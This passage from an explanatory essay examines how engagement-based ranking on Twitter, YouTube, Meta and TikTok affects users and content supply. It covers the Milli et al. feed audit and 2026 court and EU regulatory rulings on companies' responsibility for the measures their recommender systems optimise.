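The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the ranking improved the company's measure while showing people more of the kind of political tweets they said they didn't want. Across all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the engagement feed, so the audit doesn't show that the ranking made Twitter worse for them overall.

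Knowing what a company measures is not enough to predict how its system will raise that measure. The researchers expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people should return to a feed that puts them in a good mood. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit compared the feeds at only one point in time. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and if authors have learned to write what it promotes, their newest tweets will reflect that. Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effect on content could therefore be larger than the one they measured. But other experiments have not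 found lasting changes in users' political attitudes, although they didn't cover effects on what people write.

### Supply and demand

Engagement ranking may also get blamed for things that audiences wanted anyway. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) argue against what they call the "Zombie Bite" theory, that YouTube's algorithm radicalised people by learning to show them far-right videos. Horta Ribeiro (2019) thinks they raise a key issue, and quotes a passage in which they say that the audience already existed but had to settle for less extreme media. When more creators began making white nationalist videos, they argue, these viewers switched to media closer to their own views.

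Suppose 100 of 1,000 conservative viewers would like extreme videos, but nobody makes them, so all 1,000 watch mainstream conservative shows. Once the videos appear, those 100 viewers switch. The audience for extreme videos has grown from nothing to 100 without anyone changing their mind. The viewing figures would look the same if nobody had wanted the videos at first and the feed had converted 100 people.

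Milli and colleagues cite several studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which fits the demand explanation. But some of those people may have subscribed after a recommendation months earlier.

Even if existing demand explains all the viewing, the recommender system may have made the supply possible. Suppose 100 people would watch a channel regularly if they knew about it, but only 30 would find it on their own. If the channel needs 80 regular viewers to be worth running, it survives only if the feed shows it to at least 50 of the others. The feed then causes viewing that wouldn't otherwise have happened, even though it serves tastes people already had.

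Demand explains less of the Twitter results. Both feeds drew on the same person's choices about whom to follow, at least at the time of the audit, and participants rated the political tweets picked by the engagement ranking as less welcome. If the ranking had just found the political tweets people wanted, participants should have rated those tweets higher. The YouTube and Twitter findings are compatible because the first concerns who watches extreme channels and the second concerns which political tweets a ranking puts first.

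### Who answers for the measure?

A company chooses the measure its recommender system optimises and can change it, as Facebook did when it cut the weight on reshares. Describing the system as an agent is useful before launch, because an engineer who expects models and creators to find unplanned ways of raising a score is more likely to look for them. The description is less useful after harm has happened, because "the algorithm wanted engagement" leaves out the people who chose engagement as the measure, saw the results and kept it. A company can reasonably say at first that nobody intended the harm, but that excuse is much weaker once its own data has revealed the harm.

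Courts and regulators put the duty on companies in several cases in 2026, none of which depended on whether a feed is an agent. In June, a California judge refused to overturn a $6 million jury verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

In a larger case that followed in New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta in August to pay $567 million for creating a public nuisance that harmed children's mental health. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to pollution. The comparison suits an engagement objective well, since a factory's owner doesn't intend to make smoke but still has to deal with it. The judge also ordered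 a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in the state. Meta said it would appeal.

According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, the judge also held Meta responsible for the harm it contributed, even though the mental health crisis has many other causes. On that reasoning, a company couldn't escape its duty just by showing that audience demand also played a part.

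But the judge's order grants no relief concerning the design of Meta's algorithms, according to a paragraph that the blogger rawveg quotes in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*. Meta could therefore pay the whole sum and keep ranking by the same measure. The payment may still discourage Meta from doing so if the company expects other states to sue, but improving the feed wouldn't reduce the amount it owes in New Mexico.

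Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers in all these cases have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. This objection is stronger against claims about ranking than against claims about time limits or warnings, because a ranking weight is both a design choice and a choice about whose posts people see.

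European regulators have challenged the measure that the recommender optimises. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected that the more a user interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Such repetition can cause harm even when every video follows the platform's rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and effectively reduce the risks that their recommender systems create.

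TikTok already tries to break up runs of similar videos, but Isola points out that the company doesn't specify in its risk report how much repetition it allows. TikTok supports its estimate of the remaining risk partly with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules. Those figures don't measure how often someone still sees five permitted videos about weight loss in a row.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

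Ranking by explicit preferences can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones by opponents. A platform with millions of posts might do better, but it would need to check what the new measure promotes, including what creators start making in response.
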